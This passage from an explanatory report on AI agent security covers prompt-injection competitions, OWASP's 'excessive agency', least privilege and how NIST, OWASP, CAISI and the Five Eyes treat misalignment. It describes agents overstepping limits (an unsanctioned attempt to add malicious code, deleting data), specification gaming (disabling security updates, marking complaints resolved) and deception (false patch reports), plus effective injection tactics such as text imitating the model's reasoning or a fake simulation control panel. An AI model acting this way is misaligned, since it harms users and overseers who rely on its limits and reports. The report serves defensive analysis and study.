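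Other features of the competition also raised the rates. Attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a stranger sending an email usually would not. Most models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Even a 0.5% rate is worrying for an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day.

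The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute rates. Staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models did best, co-wrote the paper, but contestants attacked the models under random false names, so they could not favour any of them. General ability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The way a lab trains its models seems to matter more. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

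Three CAISI staff also co-wrote the paper, including Maia Hamin, who later worked on the draft successor to AI 100-2. So labs and NIST share data on prompt injection as well as the term.

Gray Swan ran the competition again in 2026, with rounds up to August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Scores have improved since the first round. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in the summer, failed in all 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. On 1 September Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on that benchmark. OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross. Indirect attacks, the kind that threaten an agent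 reading a stranger's email, therefore still succeeded about one time in 35.

These numbers can't be used to rank the labs, because the labs test different things. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for four kinds of agent and showed how the results worsened with repeated attempts, whereas OpenAI published a single score for known attacks on one kind and Google published none. An agent that scores zero on a lab's own scenarios may also still be vulnerable to new attacks, as CAISI's tests had shown. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and that Claude for Chrome was among their targets.

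More attack data may help less than expected. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reported research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large set of attacks can be one attack repeated. The Gray Swan competition was vulnerable to this problem because its organisers removed only exact duplicates. Their largest family of near-identical attacks contained 63 entries, all from one contestant.

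### SQL injection, confused deputies and con artists

Security specialists disagree about what kind of problem prompt injection is, and their comparisons imply different defences. If it resembles SQL injection, engineers could largely eliminate it by finding a way to keep instructions and data apart. CAISI started from this diagnosis in a 2025 post, describing hijacking as the latest form of a long-standing failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

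David C argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token, and training it to favour some text over other text does not create such a boundary. He had noticed that colleagues with experience in web security assumed the two problems were alike. People who expect a complete fix may buy a product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and may connect a model to sensitive systems because they trust that product. SQL injection took more than a decade of breaches to bring under control, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if companies add models to most of their software with that expectation.

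David C suggested treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. In the standard example, from the 1980s, a compiler had permission to write to a system folder, and a user without that permission got it to overwrite the billing records there. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks nobody can fully fix a language model. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model has, and limit the damage with ordinary software that the model cannot override. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model reading someone's text has no more privileges than that person. An agent reading the restructuring email would then lose access to employee records until it had finished with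 the message.

OpenAI prefers a comparison with social engineering, the manipulation of people by fraudsters. In December 2025 it likened injection to online scams and, Fortune (2025) reported, said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In March 2026 it developed the idea with the example of a customer service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie or make threats, so the employer caps refunds and flags suspicious messages instead of relying on the worker never to be fooled. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human in the agent's position would need. One such control in ChatGPT detects when information it learned in a conversation is about to go to a third party, then either asks the user or blocks the transfer.

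In practice, both comparisons lead to limits on what a deceived agent can do. OpenAI and David C disagree about how far to trust the model. OpenAI says that its safety training defeats most of the attacks it knows about, and expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would. David C considers the remaining risk permanent, and says that an organisation that cannot tolerate it should not use a language model for the job. Test results so far partly support both views. Attack success rates have fallen quickly with better training, as OpenAI's view would predict, but a determined attacker with several attempts still sometimes gets through.

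The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison misleading, and the competition data show where it fails. Some successful attacks used familiar pressure tactics, such as promising the model a reward or threatening it with termination. But the most effective strategy was to plant text that imitated the model's own reasoning, and a human employee would not mistake a customer's message for his own thoughts. The most widely reusable attack was a false claim that the model was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A scam that fools one employee may fail on the next, whereas an attack that fools one copy of a model may work at thousands of companies that run the same model. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to favor the comparison, because it makes the remaining failures look like a normal part of doing business.

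The SQL comparison also still has some value. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, whose 2025 work David C cites, moved the boundary out of the model and into the software around it. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, and another reads the untrusted text but cannot call any tools. This comes close to what Willison hoped for in 2022, but the agent cannot easily change its plan in response to what it reads.

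### The attacker in the definition

All three comparisons involve an attacker and a model that would otherwise have done its job. The tests are built on the same assumption. In AgentDojo, an attack succeeds when the agent completes the planted task, so an agent that ignored that task but deleted the user's files on its own initiative would count as having resisted. This is a sensible way to measure hijacking, but a customer would be wrong to read a low attack success rate as a general safety score. The PocketOS deletion would not have raised the rate, because by the available accounts nobody had planted any instructions. In a brief on agent security, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, lists hijacking as an attack and puts "misbehaviors" under a separate heading because they arise from developers' inability to guarantee reliable behaviour.

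An agent can make the same mistake without an attacker. Suppose a colleague's email mentions that an old project folder can go once Friday's audit is over, and an agent that was only supposed to summarise the inbox deletes the folder on Wednesday. As with the poisoned email, the agent has acted on text it should only have reported. CAISI's definition excludes this case because the instruction was not malicious. The case fits OWASP's list for LLM applications, which includes unintentional injections. In OWASP's example, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by using a language model to polish a CV. But OWASP's newer entry on agent goal hijack covers what attackers do, so accidental cases fit the list for LLM applications more easily than the one for agents.

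The assumption that the model is otherwise well behaved is hard to check after an incident. Dziemian and colleagues note that a compromised model may invent a plausible explanation for what it did. A user who receives a false report cannot tell whether the agent was covering for an attacker or hiding a shortcut of its own. Planted text in the agent's logs suggests an attack but does not prove that the text caused the action. An investigator could rerun the task without the text to see whether the agent still misbehaves. One rerun would be weak evidence, because attacks that succeeded in the competition often failed when the organisers retried them on the same model.

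## Excessive agency, least privilege and authorised scope

An operator can limit in advance what an agent is able to do, even when nobody can tell whether an attacker or the agent itself caused a harmful action. OWASP calls the lack of such limits *excessive agency*. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The vulnerability lies in which systems developers connect the model to and the conditions they set for using them, rather than in the output itself.

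OWASP gives three root causes of excessive agency. Excessive functionality means that the agent has tools or functions its task does not need, as when a developer wants an agent to read documents and installs a ready-made extension that can also change and delete them. Excessive permissions means that other systems allow the agent to do more than its task requires, as when an extension that only has to read a database logs in with an account that can also add, alter and delete records. Excessive autonomy means that the agent can take a high-impact action, such as deleting a user's documents, without anyone confirming it.

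PocketOS had at least two of these problems. The token gave access to the whole Railway account, which was excessive permission, and Railway's interface ran the deletion without requiring anyone's approval, which was excessive autonomy. Whether the agent also had excessive functionality is debatable, because OWASP advises against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command, but a programming agent is of little use without them.

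### Attacks, errors and misalignment in OWASP's wording

OWASP's definition of excessive agency has never depended on why the model malfunctions. The 2023 entry, *LLM08*, covered damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", and its examples of causes were invented facts, prompt injection, malicious plugins, badly written prompts and poorly performing models. The 2025 edition kept the phrase and added "manipulated" to the kinds of output and compromised fellow agents to the triggers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the August 2026 edition has the same three root causes and three kinds of output as the 2025 edition.

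Neither OWASP's 2023 list of triggers nor its 2025 list includes misalignment. The definition still covers a misaligned model because it applies whatever causes the model to "malfunction", although that is an awkward word for a model competently pursuing the wrong aim. The omission could affect testing, because a team that works through OWASP's triggers will plant injections and write vague prompts but may never check whether the model oversteps when nothing has confused it.

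Google uses the term more narrowly than OWASP. Android Developers' guide for app makers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, describes a model with overly broad permissions that someone can trick into harmful actions. It recommends the same fixes as OWASP: fewer and more specific tools, fewer permissions, and human approval for high-impact operations. These fixes also make an app safer against the model's own mistakes, even if the developer had only attackers in mind.

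### From eighth place to third

Excessive agency ranked eighth on OWASP's 2023 list of risks for LLM applications, sixth in 2025 and third in the edition that OWASP (2026) published on 3 August. That edition was the first to combine OWASP's usual vote of practitioners with incident data. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security testing company Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

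The rankings from incidents and votes sometimes differed sharply. Incidents alone would have put prompt injection outside the top ten, but the vote kept it first. OWASP's explanation is that security teams defend heavily against injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. This may be true, but the incident count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk. Misinformation, meaning false output that people or programs act on, received few votes despite many incidents.

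Votes and incidents were closer for excessive agency. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgment and the record agree most clearly, in the release from the OWASP GenAI Security Project. Invicti says the same in one passage, but elsewhere describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry with full agreement. Invicti also calls excessive agency's three-place rise the biggest on the list, although its own figures show that unbounded consumption, the overuse of costly computing, rose four places.

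The ranking is better evidence of practitioners' concern than of how often agents overstep. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products, so they probably miss most cases where an agent does damage with a valid password. The category can also be stretched to cover almost any harmful action, because someone can say afterwards that the agent should have asked first and so had too much autonomy.

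Claw Times, a news site giving a second-hand account, reports that OWASP's round-up for early 2026 listed an agent that deleted a user's inbox as an example of excessive autonomy. The round-up also filed a breach of Mexican government agencies under excessive agency. In that breach, attackers used Claude to automate their work, and about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data leaked. If the report is right, OWASP applied the same label to an agent that overstepped its user's wishes and to an AI tool that did what its users wanted.

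The 2026 edition also distinguishes between OWASP's two lists. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts and has its own tools and memory. Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the project had already discussed excessive agency but needed to go into more depth for agents. The agentic list has no entry called "excessive agency", and its closest entries are tool misuse, which can result from excess privilege, and identity and privilege abuse.

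### Least privilege and least agency

Least privilege, the older rule behind these ideas, is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a paper on keeping users' information separate on shared computers. Their main reason was that the rule "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". They compared it to the military practice of telling people only what they need to know.

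Even in 1975, the case for least privilege did not depend on there being an attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder also proposed complete mediation, the rule that a system must check every access to every object, and OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency recommends it by name. NIST's catalogue of safeguards applies least privilege to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users". That phrase describes an email agent well, although NIST wrote it long before such agents existed.

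OWASP's agentic list adds the principle of *least agency*. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) explains it as giving agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, says agents should have no more autonomy than the business problem justifies. These versions can conflict, because a company might have a good business reason to let an agent answer complaints overnight even if the task is neither safe nor bounded.

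Auth0, which sells login software, says agents add a new variable, autonomy, to least privilege. OWASP's third root cause already contained the idea, but the agentic list makes it a principle for designing the whole system. This principle is harder to apply than least privilege. An administrator can list an account's permissions and remove some, but there is no equivalent list for autonomy, which depends on how many steps the agent takes between checks, how far it may reinterpret the task and whether anyone can undo the result.

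### One email agent, several causes

OWASP illustrates excessive agency with an assistant that summarises a person's incoming mail. The developer has chosen an extension that can also send messages, so an attacker's email can trick the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. OWASP offers a fix for each root cause: an extension that can only read mail, a read-only login to the mail service, and a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft.

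Least privilege leads to the read-only extension and login. Least agency also covers whether the assistant runs only on request or watches the inbox all day, and whether it may follow links it finds there. If the owner later wants the assistant to answer mail as well, it needs to be able to send, so least privilege allows sending, perhaps only to people already in the conversation. Least agency would still require the owner's approval for some replies, such as those that promise money.

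The same forwarding could happen without an attacker. The assistant might misread "share this with the team" and send a whole folder. Or a model that training has rewarded for finishing tasks might send private records to an outside service because that gets the work done faster. The limits work differently in each case:

| Why the assistant forwards private mail | Read-only login | User must press "send" | Training against injection |
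|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker planted instructions | Blocks it | Blocks it if the user notices | Often prevents it |
| The model misread the request | Blocks it | Blocks it if the user notices | Little effect |
| The model uses means its user did not intend | Blocks it | Blocks it if the user notices and the draft is honest | Little effect |

The read-only login works in every row because the mail service applies the same restriction whatever the reason for a request. Approval is less reliable because it depends on what the user sees. An operator can therefore limit some of the damage from misalignment without being able to detect it, though people disagree about whether the problem needs more attention than that.

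An assistant with a read-only login can still leak data. In EchoLeak, the data left when the victim's browser tried to load an image, without Copilot sending any email. An operator therefore has to count displaying web images among the assistant's functions, although few people would think of it as one.

### Scope in the labs' guidance

In its March 2026 letter to CAISI, Anthropic sorted the controls on an agent into four layers: the model, the tools, the harness and the execution environment. These correspond to the four parts in its later essay on agents, but the letter is more definite about which matter for security. Anthropic wrote that most testing concentrates on the model, whereas the harness and the environment determine what happens when the model fails. A model that falls for an injection may do little harm inside a tight sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a program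 can reach, but could do serious harm if it has broad file access and stored passwords.

Anthropic applies least privilege most directly to tools, and also to what each tool can access. An agent that reads email may not need to read all of it, and one that makes payments need not be able to pay anyone it chooses. The protocols that connect agents to tools vary in how well they support such fine limits. For the agent's environment, Anthropic recommends credentials that cover only the task at hand. It also concedes that an agent meant to handle any request needs broad access by design, so the other layers must provide more of the protection.

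OWASP's three root causes mostly concern the layers outside the model. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, said in OWASP's September release that security has to assume AI will "sometimes fail or be fooled". Anthropic agrees that no model will be perfectly robust, but it also trains Claude to limit itself by asking when a request is unclear. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest tasks. This figure does not measure how often Claude asked when it should have, and Anthropic admits that Claude may not always stop at the right moments.

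Anthropic has reservations about constant approval, OWASP's remedy for excessive autonomy, because people who face hundreds of requests in a session start clicking through them. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic concludes that they oversee the agent differently, not less, and favours showing users a plan before the work begins. Anthropic profits when customers let agents run for longer, but it is right that frequent approval requests weaken oversight, since someone who presses "send" on fifty drafts a day will not read them all carefully.

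OpenAI addresses part of its guidance on scope to the model itself. The 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, required models that act on their own to stay within an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope specifies which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. This is close to least agency, except that it relies on the model to observe the limit rather than on external controls to enforce it.

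OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the document is now founded on faithfulness to human intent, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value. In OpenAI's view, more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. A mail login's permissions determine whether a model can delete messages, but a model that follows intent also has to judge whether "tidy up my inbox" includes deleting any.

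In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Because the report listed these problems together, it is unclear how much overstepping alone affected the decision. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

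In security, authorisation usually means a system's decision to accept a request. Railway authorised the PocketOS deletion in this sense when it accepted the token. The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra use "authorised" differently, to describe a task that the people in charge wanted done. A model can exceed such a task even if every computer it contacts accepts every request. A security team would normally narrow such a model's access, whereas OpenAI held the model back.

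### NIST's overlays and OWASP's control standard

Permissions are easier to check when buyers and auditors have a common list of safeguards. NIST proposed a series of overlays to adapt its catalogue of safeguards to AI systems in August 2025, before companies asked CAISI for them. Two of the five proposed uses involved agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together. An overlay for agents could spell out what the catalogue's rule on least privilege requires of an agent's tools and credentials.

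Least privilege also depends on identity, because a mail service can give an agent narrower rights than its owner only if the service can tell the two apart. An assistant that logs in as its owner has all the owner's rights, and the log will record the owner as the sender of its messages. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which works with companies on practical security problems, addressed agent identity and authorisation in a concept paper that Anthropic welcomed. Booth's design tenets followed in October.

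Identity becomes more complicated when agents delegate. If an email agent asks a calendar agent to arrange a meeting, the calendar agent might inherit the email agent's access to the inbox, or pass its credentials on to a third agent. Anthropic told CAISI that permissions between agents are a significant unsolved problem and that the right approach will vary with a system's design.

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is about enforcing limits while an agent runs. Bargury helped create it, and Zenity staff were coordinating the project when it launched in May 2026. It now belongs to OWASP, which announced the donation in September. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes it as an open way for agent platforms to provide hooks, points at which outside software can intervene. The launch announcement from Agent Control Standard explains the process:

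1. The agent reaches a hook, for example when it receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory or moves from planning to acting.
2. The platform sends the proposed action to a separate checker, called a Guardian Agent.
3. The checker applies the organisation's policy and allows, denies or modifies the action before it takes effect.

A company could use this to stop its email agent from writing to outside addresses, or to remove an attachment and let the rest of the message through. A fixed rule holds however persuasive the attacker's email is, whereas a checker that relies on a language model could also be fooled. The standard provides a place to enforce the policy, but the company still has to decide what the agent may do.

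The standard is also young. According to a copy of the project's readme on GitHub, *Agent Control Standard*, version 0.1 is a public preview, and a working agent that supports "deny" and "modify" is planned for version 3. The copy may be out of date. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same abbreviation and a similar purpose, so a vendor's claim to support "ACS" could refer to either.

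Blair Hayes, writing for the news site Forkast, notes that OWASP's standard, NIST's standards initiative and the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after open protocols for agents, are not formally coordinated. Hayes still expects their work to converge, though the two meanings of ACS are a small sign that this may take some time.

### Harm from access the task needs

An agent's failure can be a failure of least privilege even when the agent stays within its technical limits. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. They did not have to escape the test environment to do this. Bhushan argues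 that the agents' available capability was broader than their intended authority. Tighter limits on which outside sites the agents could reach would have blocked at least some of these actions.

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* similarly warns that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. Microsoft attributes this to unclear boundaries, broad permissions or loosely governed tools. An operator can correct all of these, but that is not always enough, because an agent can do harm even with only the access its task requires.

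Suppose the owner of the email agent asks it to delete old newsletters. The agent needs permission to delete mail, and mail services do not usually offer one limited to newsletters. The agent mistakes a supplier's monthly price notice for a newsletter and deletes it. Anthropic's letter includes a similar case, in which an agent deletes more email than its user meant. Narrower permissions would make the task impossible, but the operator can limit the harm by keeping deleted messages for a month, much as Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours.

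Delay does not help when the agent replies to a customer and wrongly promises a refund. The agent needs the email tool and is writing to the right person, and the message cannot be taken back once the customer has read it. OpenAI's suggestion of a cap on refunds would limit what the payment system pays out, but it would not stop the agent from making the promise. OWASP also recommends logging and limits on how fast an agent can act, but it acknowledges that these reduce the damage from excessive agency without preventing it, and this agent's functions and permissions were not excessive.

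OWASP could still say that the agent had too much autonomy, because a person could have read the reply first. But by that reasoning, any agent whose owner does not check all its work has excessive agency, and the term no longer distinguishes a badly configured agent from a well-configured one that made a mistake.

The mail summariser with a read-only login is the hardest case. It cannot send, delete or change anything, but it can leave a contract deadline out of the summary, and its owner may then miss the deadline. The login cannot be narrower, because the summariser has to read the messages it summarises. The owner could catch the omission by also reading the inbox, but the summariser was meant to save them from doing that.

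## Misalignment and specification gaming in security guidance

A mail summariser might leave out a contract deadline because it misread the email, or because its owner asked for "anything urgent" without saying whether a deadline three weeks away counts. Or training might have taught the model that people like short summaries, so it habitually drops awkward details. The owner sees the same summary in each case, but a clearer instruction would not fix a habit learned in training. Alignment researchers have terms for such habits, and security bodies have been adopting those terms since 2024, sometimes with a different meaning.

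### What the words mean to alignment researchers

"Alignment" became a common name for the field in the mid-2010s. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was writing about aligning machines' values with human ones, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, used the word for its research programme. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) defines misalignment broadly, as a mismatch between an AI system's objectives, actions or behaviour and human values, intentions or expectations. MIRI adds that the risks it means do not come from a lack of ability, which excludes errors such as spelling mistakes. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed a narrower test, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Such an AI can still fail, because it may be wrong about what the person wants or how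 to achieve it.

The term "specification gaming" spread through a list of examples that Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind began in 2018. She and her colleagues defined it in 2020 as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In a well-known case from OpenAI, a program learning a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. Its developers wanted it to finish the race, but it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished.

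A correct reward does not guarantee the right goal either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. During training, running right had usually led to the coin, so the program learned the wrong goal without gaming its reward.

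"Deceptive behaviour" has a broad and a narrow meaning. A 2024 survey by Peter Park and colleagues defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of something other than the truth, which assumes nothing about what the model believes. The narrow meaning is deceptive alignment, a term from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which a model with an unintended goal behaves well in training so that its developers will not change it, and then pursues that goal once it is in use.

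One agent can illustrate most of these terms. Suppose an administrator tells it to keep a company server online as much as possible:

| What the agent does | What went wrong | Usual term |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads a log and restarts a healthy server | The agent lacked skill or information | Error |
| Told to avoid restarts "this weekend", restarts the server on Friday night | The words allowed two readings | Ambiguous instruction |
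| Turns off security updates, because they require restarts | The goal left out something the administrator wanted | Specification gaming |
| Turns off the updates and reports that the server is fully patched | The agent gave the administrator a false belief to protect its result | Deceptive behaviour |

The boundaries are less clear in practice. Anthropic gave CAISI the example of a user who asks an agent to delete the past month's emails "and all emails from a specific person". The user wants to delete only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. Anthropic presents this as an agent finding a path that the user never meant to authorise. But the agent's reading is the more literal one, and most people would blame the wording of the request. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing the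 description of a calendar invitation. That agent might be aligned by Christiano's test, since it was trying to help, but it would be misaligned under a definition that includes unintended means.

Investigators can rarely tell from a single incident which term applies. The false patch report might be a mistake if the agent had checked the wrong machine. Before calling it deception, an investigator would want to see the agent repeatedly make false reports that made its results look better.

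### How NIST dropped misalignment from its 2024 profile

NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile, applies NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to models that generate text, images and other content. The April 2024 draft listed several risks under the heading "Human-AI Configuration", including over-reliance, "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". Anthropic quotes this passage in its letter.

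In June 2024, MIRI asked NIST to move misalignment out of Human-AI Configuration and into a separate category. It argued that misalignment needs its own measurements and safeguards and can arise without any human interacting with the system. The new category would cover unwanted goal-directed behaviour, mis-specified goals, deception and power-seeking, while Human-AI Configuration would keep the problems of human psychology.

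NIST did only half of this, removing misalignment from its old place without giving it a new one. In the final version of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from July 2024, Human-AI Configuration covers people who treat an AI system as human, distrust it without reason, defer to it too readily or become emotionally entangled with it. Misalignment is not one of the twelve risks listed.

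The final text does not discuss the removal, but NIST's rule for selecting risks may explain it. NIST limited the profile to risks with empirical evidence and left out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. MIRI had conceded that systems at the time lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger. But the rule would not justify leaving out every form of misalignment, because researchers had already documented MIRI's example, sycophancy, in deployed chatbots, where a model tells users what it expects they want to hear.

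Anthropic told CAISI that the final version dropped the draft's language "entirely". That is true of the definition of the risk but not of the whole document. An appendix still lists "misalignment between systems and users", misuse and inappropriate repurposing as problems that acceptable-use policies can help reduce. In that list, "misalignment" suggests a poor fit between a tool and how people use it. One of the document's suggested actions is for organisations to verify a system's "alignment with intended purpose", which is closer to the researchers' meaning.

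NIST also weakened its treatment of deception. The draft described deceptive behaviour by AI systems as a risk in itself. The final text treats it as one consequence of confabulation, the production of confident falsehoods, and warns that a model could deceive people by falsely asserting that it is human. Park's survey is still in the bibliography.

MIRI's influence is easier to see in the suggested actions. NIST included, almost word for word, its proposal to review guardrails regularly, especially when a system operates in novel circumstances. MIRI also wanted developers to evaluate a system "for its ability to circumvent security and safety measures", but NIST changed this to evaluating the system's "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures". MIRI was worried that the AI system itself would get round safeguards, while NIST's wording suggests that someone may get round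 the system's safeguards. A company could carry out NIST's action by hiring people to jailbreak its chatbot, without testing what the model does when a safeguard blocks its goal.

MIRI had also asked that red teams test powerful systems as though the systems themselves were working against the safeguards. NIST's corresponding red-teaming list covers people who abuse a model to attack others and people who attack the model, for instance by prompt injection. By mid-2024, NIST had received a description of the misaligned model as a possible adversary, but almost all the adversaries in the document it had published were human.

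### OWASP's entry on misaligned and deceptive behaviour

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agents, first appeared in February and reached version 1.1 in December. It gives misalignment its own entry, T7, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", which covers agents that take harmful or disallowed actions and give deceptive responses to meet their objectives. An agent can do this without an attacker, and a separate entry, T6, covers people who manipulate an agent's goals.

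OWASP thus kept the researchers' idea that the agent's own objective can be the source of harm. Its main change was to combine misalignment and deception in one threat, although either can occur without the other. An agent that turns off security updates and says so is misaligned, on the broad definition, but not deceptive, while one that bluffs in a negotiation because its user told it to is deceptive but does what its user wants. The two also need different checks. A log of the agent's actions would expose the disabled updates, but someone would have to compare the false patch report with the state of the server to discover that it was false.

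A catalogue of threats also gives each item a code and links it to others. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that reproduces the list, pairs T7 with the entry on misinformation in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications and T6 with the entry on prompt injection. Misinformation is a loose match for T7, since it covers any false output that people act on. The usual defence, checking a model's answers against reliable sources, would catch a mistake about which version of a program is current, but would do little about an agent that has the correct version number and misreports it to finish a task.

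OWASP's agentic Top 10, published in the same month as version 1.1, has no entry with the same name as T7. The closest entry is "rogue agents", and security bodies disagree on what that term covers.

### CAISI's third category of risk

In January 2026 CAISI brought the researchers' vocabulary back into NIST's documents. Its request for information divides the risks from machine learning models inside agents into three categories. The first is adversarial attack, either while a model is in use, as in indirect prompt injection, or during training, through poisoned data. The second is the deliberate backdoor, a hidden behaviour built into a model. The third is that "uncompromised models" may still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity. NIST's examples are models that exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives.

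Four days later, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* presented the categories slightly differently. The announcement moved data poisoning from attacks to insecure models, and it described the third risk as actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". This wording is slightly broader than the notice's. If someone poisons a model's training data and the model deletes files months later while handling an ordinary request, the announcement's description fits because there is no adversarial input at that moment. The notice would exclude the case because the model was compromised. The announcement's wording is easier to apply, because an operator can inspect what an agent has just read more easily than the training data of a model it rents.

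CAISI kept the researchers' term "specification gaming" and, like them, did not require an attacker. It added a requirement that the misaligned objective threaten one of the three security properties. The disabled updates clearly qualify because an unpatched server is open to intruders, but sycophantic advice usually would not, even from a badly misaligned model.

A customer service agent is harder to classify. Suppose its developers reward it for the number of complaints it resolves, and it learns to mark complaints as resolved when customers stop replying. No outsider sees the data, and the system keeps running. It is debatable whether the records have lost integrity. They are now false, but the security definition is about improper alteration, and the company gave the agent the job of updating them and permission to do so. Researchers would readily call the behavior specification gaming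 either way.

CAISI's phrase "or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives" also simplifies how the terms relate, because it treats specification gaming as one way of pursuing a misaligned objective. In the boat race, the program pursued exactly the objective it had been given, but that objective was flawed. A developer can fix this by correcting the reward, whereas a model that learned the wrong goal from a good reward needs different training.

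The request does not mention misaligned objectives again after its background section. Its questions cover threats, risks and vulnerabilities in general, and its example of a safeguard within the model is better resistance to prompt injection. Respondents could still write about misalignment, as Anthropic did, and some questions apply whether or not misalignment is the cause, such as one about ways to undo an agent's unwanted actions.

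### The behaviour risks in the Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, the Five Eyes agencies covered the subject at greater length under the heading of behaviour risks, which they describe as the ways agents may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable. The heading covers goal misalignment, deceptive behaviour, unexpected capabilities and manipulation by malicious actors. CAISI separates these problems by cause, so prompt injection and specification gaming fall into different categories. The agencies group the two together because in both cases the agent behaves badly.

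The agencies use the disabled security updates as an example of specification gaming. Their definition closely follows the research, describing shortcuts or loopholes that technically achieve a goal but go against its intention. The agencies then add "or create security vulnerabilities", so a shortcut can count even if the person who set the goal would have been happy with it, for example if an agent opens a port in the firewall to finish a backup sooner.

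A few pages before the uptime example, the Australian Signals Directorate lists measurable goals among the key attributes of an agent and gives the example "minimise downtime for this server". This is nearly the same goal that leads the agent to disable updates in the uptime example. Engineers like such goals because they can measure them, but the measurement doesn't cover everything else the owner cares about. The guidance does not connect the two passages, although together they would make a good warning to anyone writing instructions for an agent.

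The agencies also count misread intentions as goal misalignment. Researchers who follow Christiano would leave those out. The broader grouping makes some practical sense for an operator, since clearer goals and firmer limits help in both cases. It is less useful for choosing a model. If a clearer instruction fixes the problem, the operator can keep the model, but a model that exploits loopholes will probably exploit another one in the new instruction.

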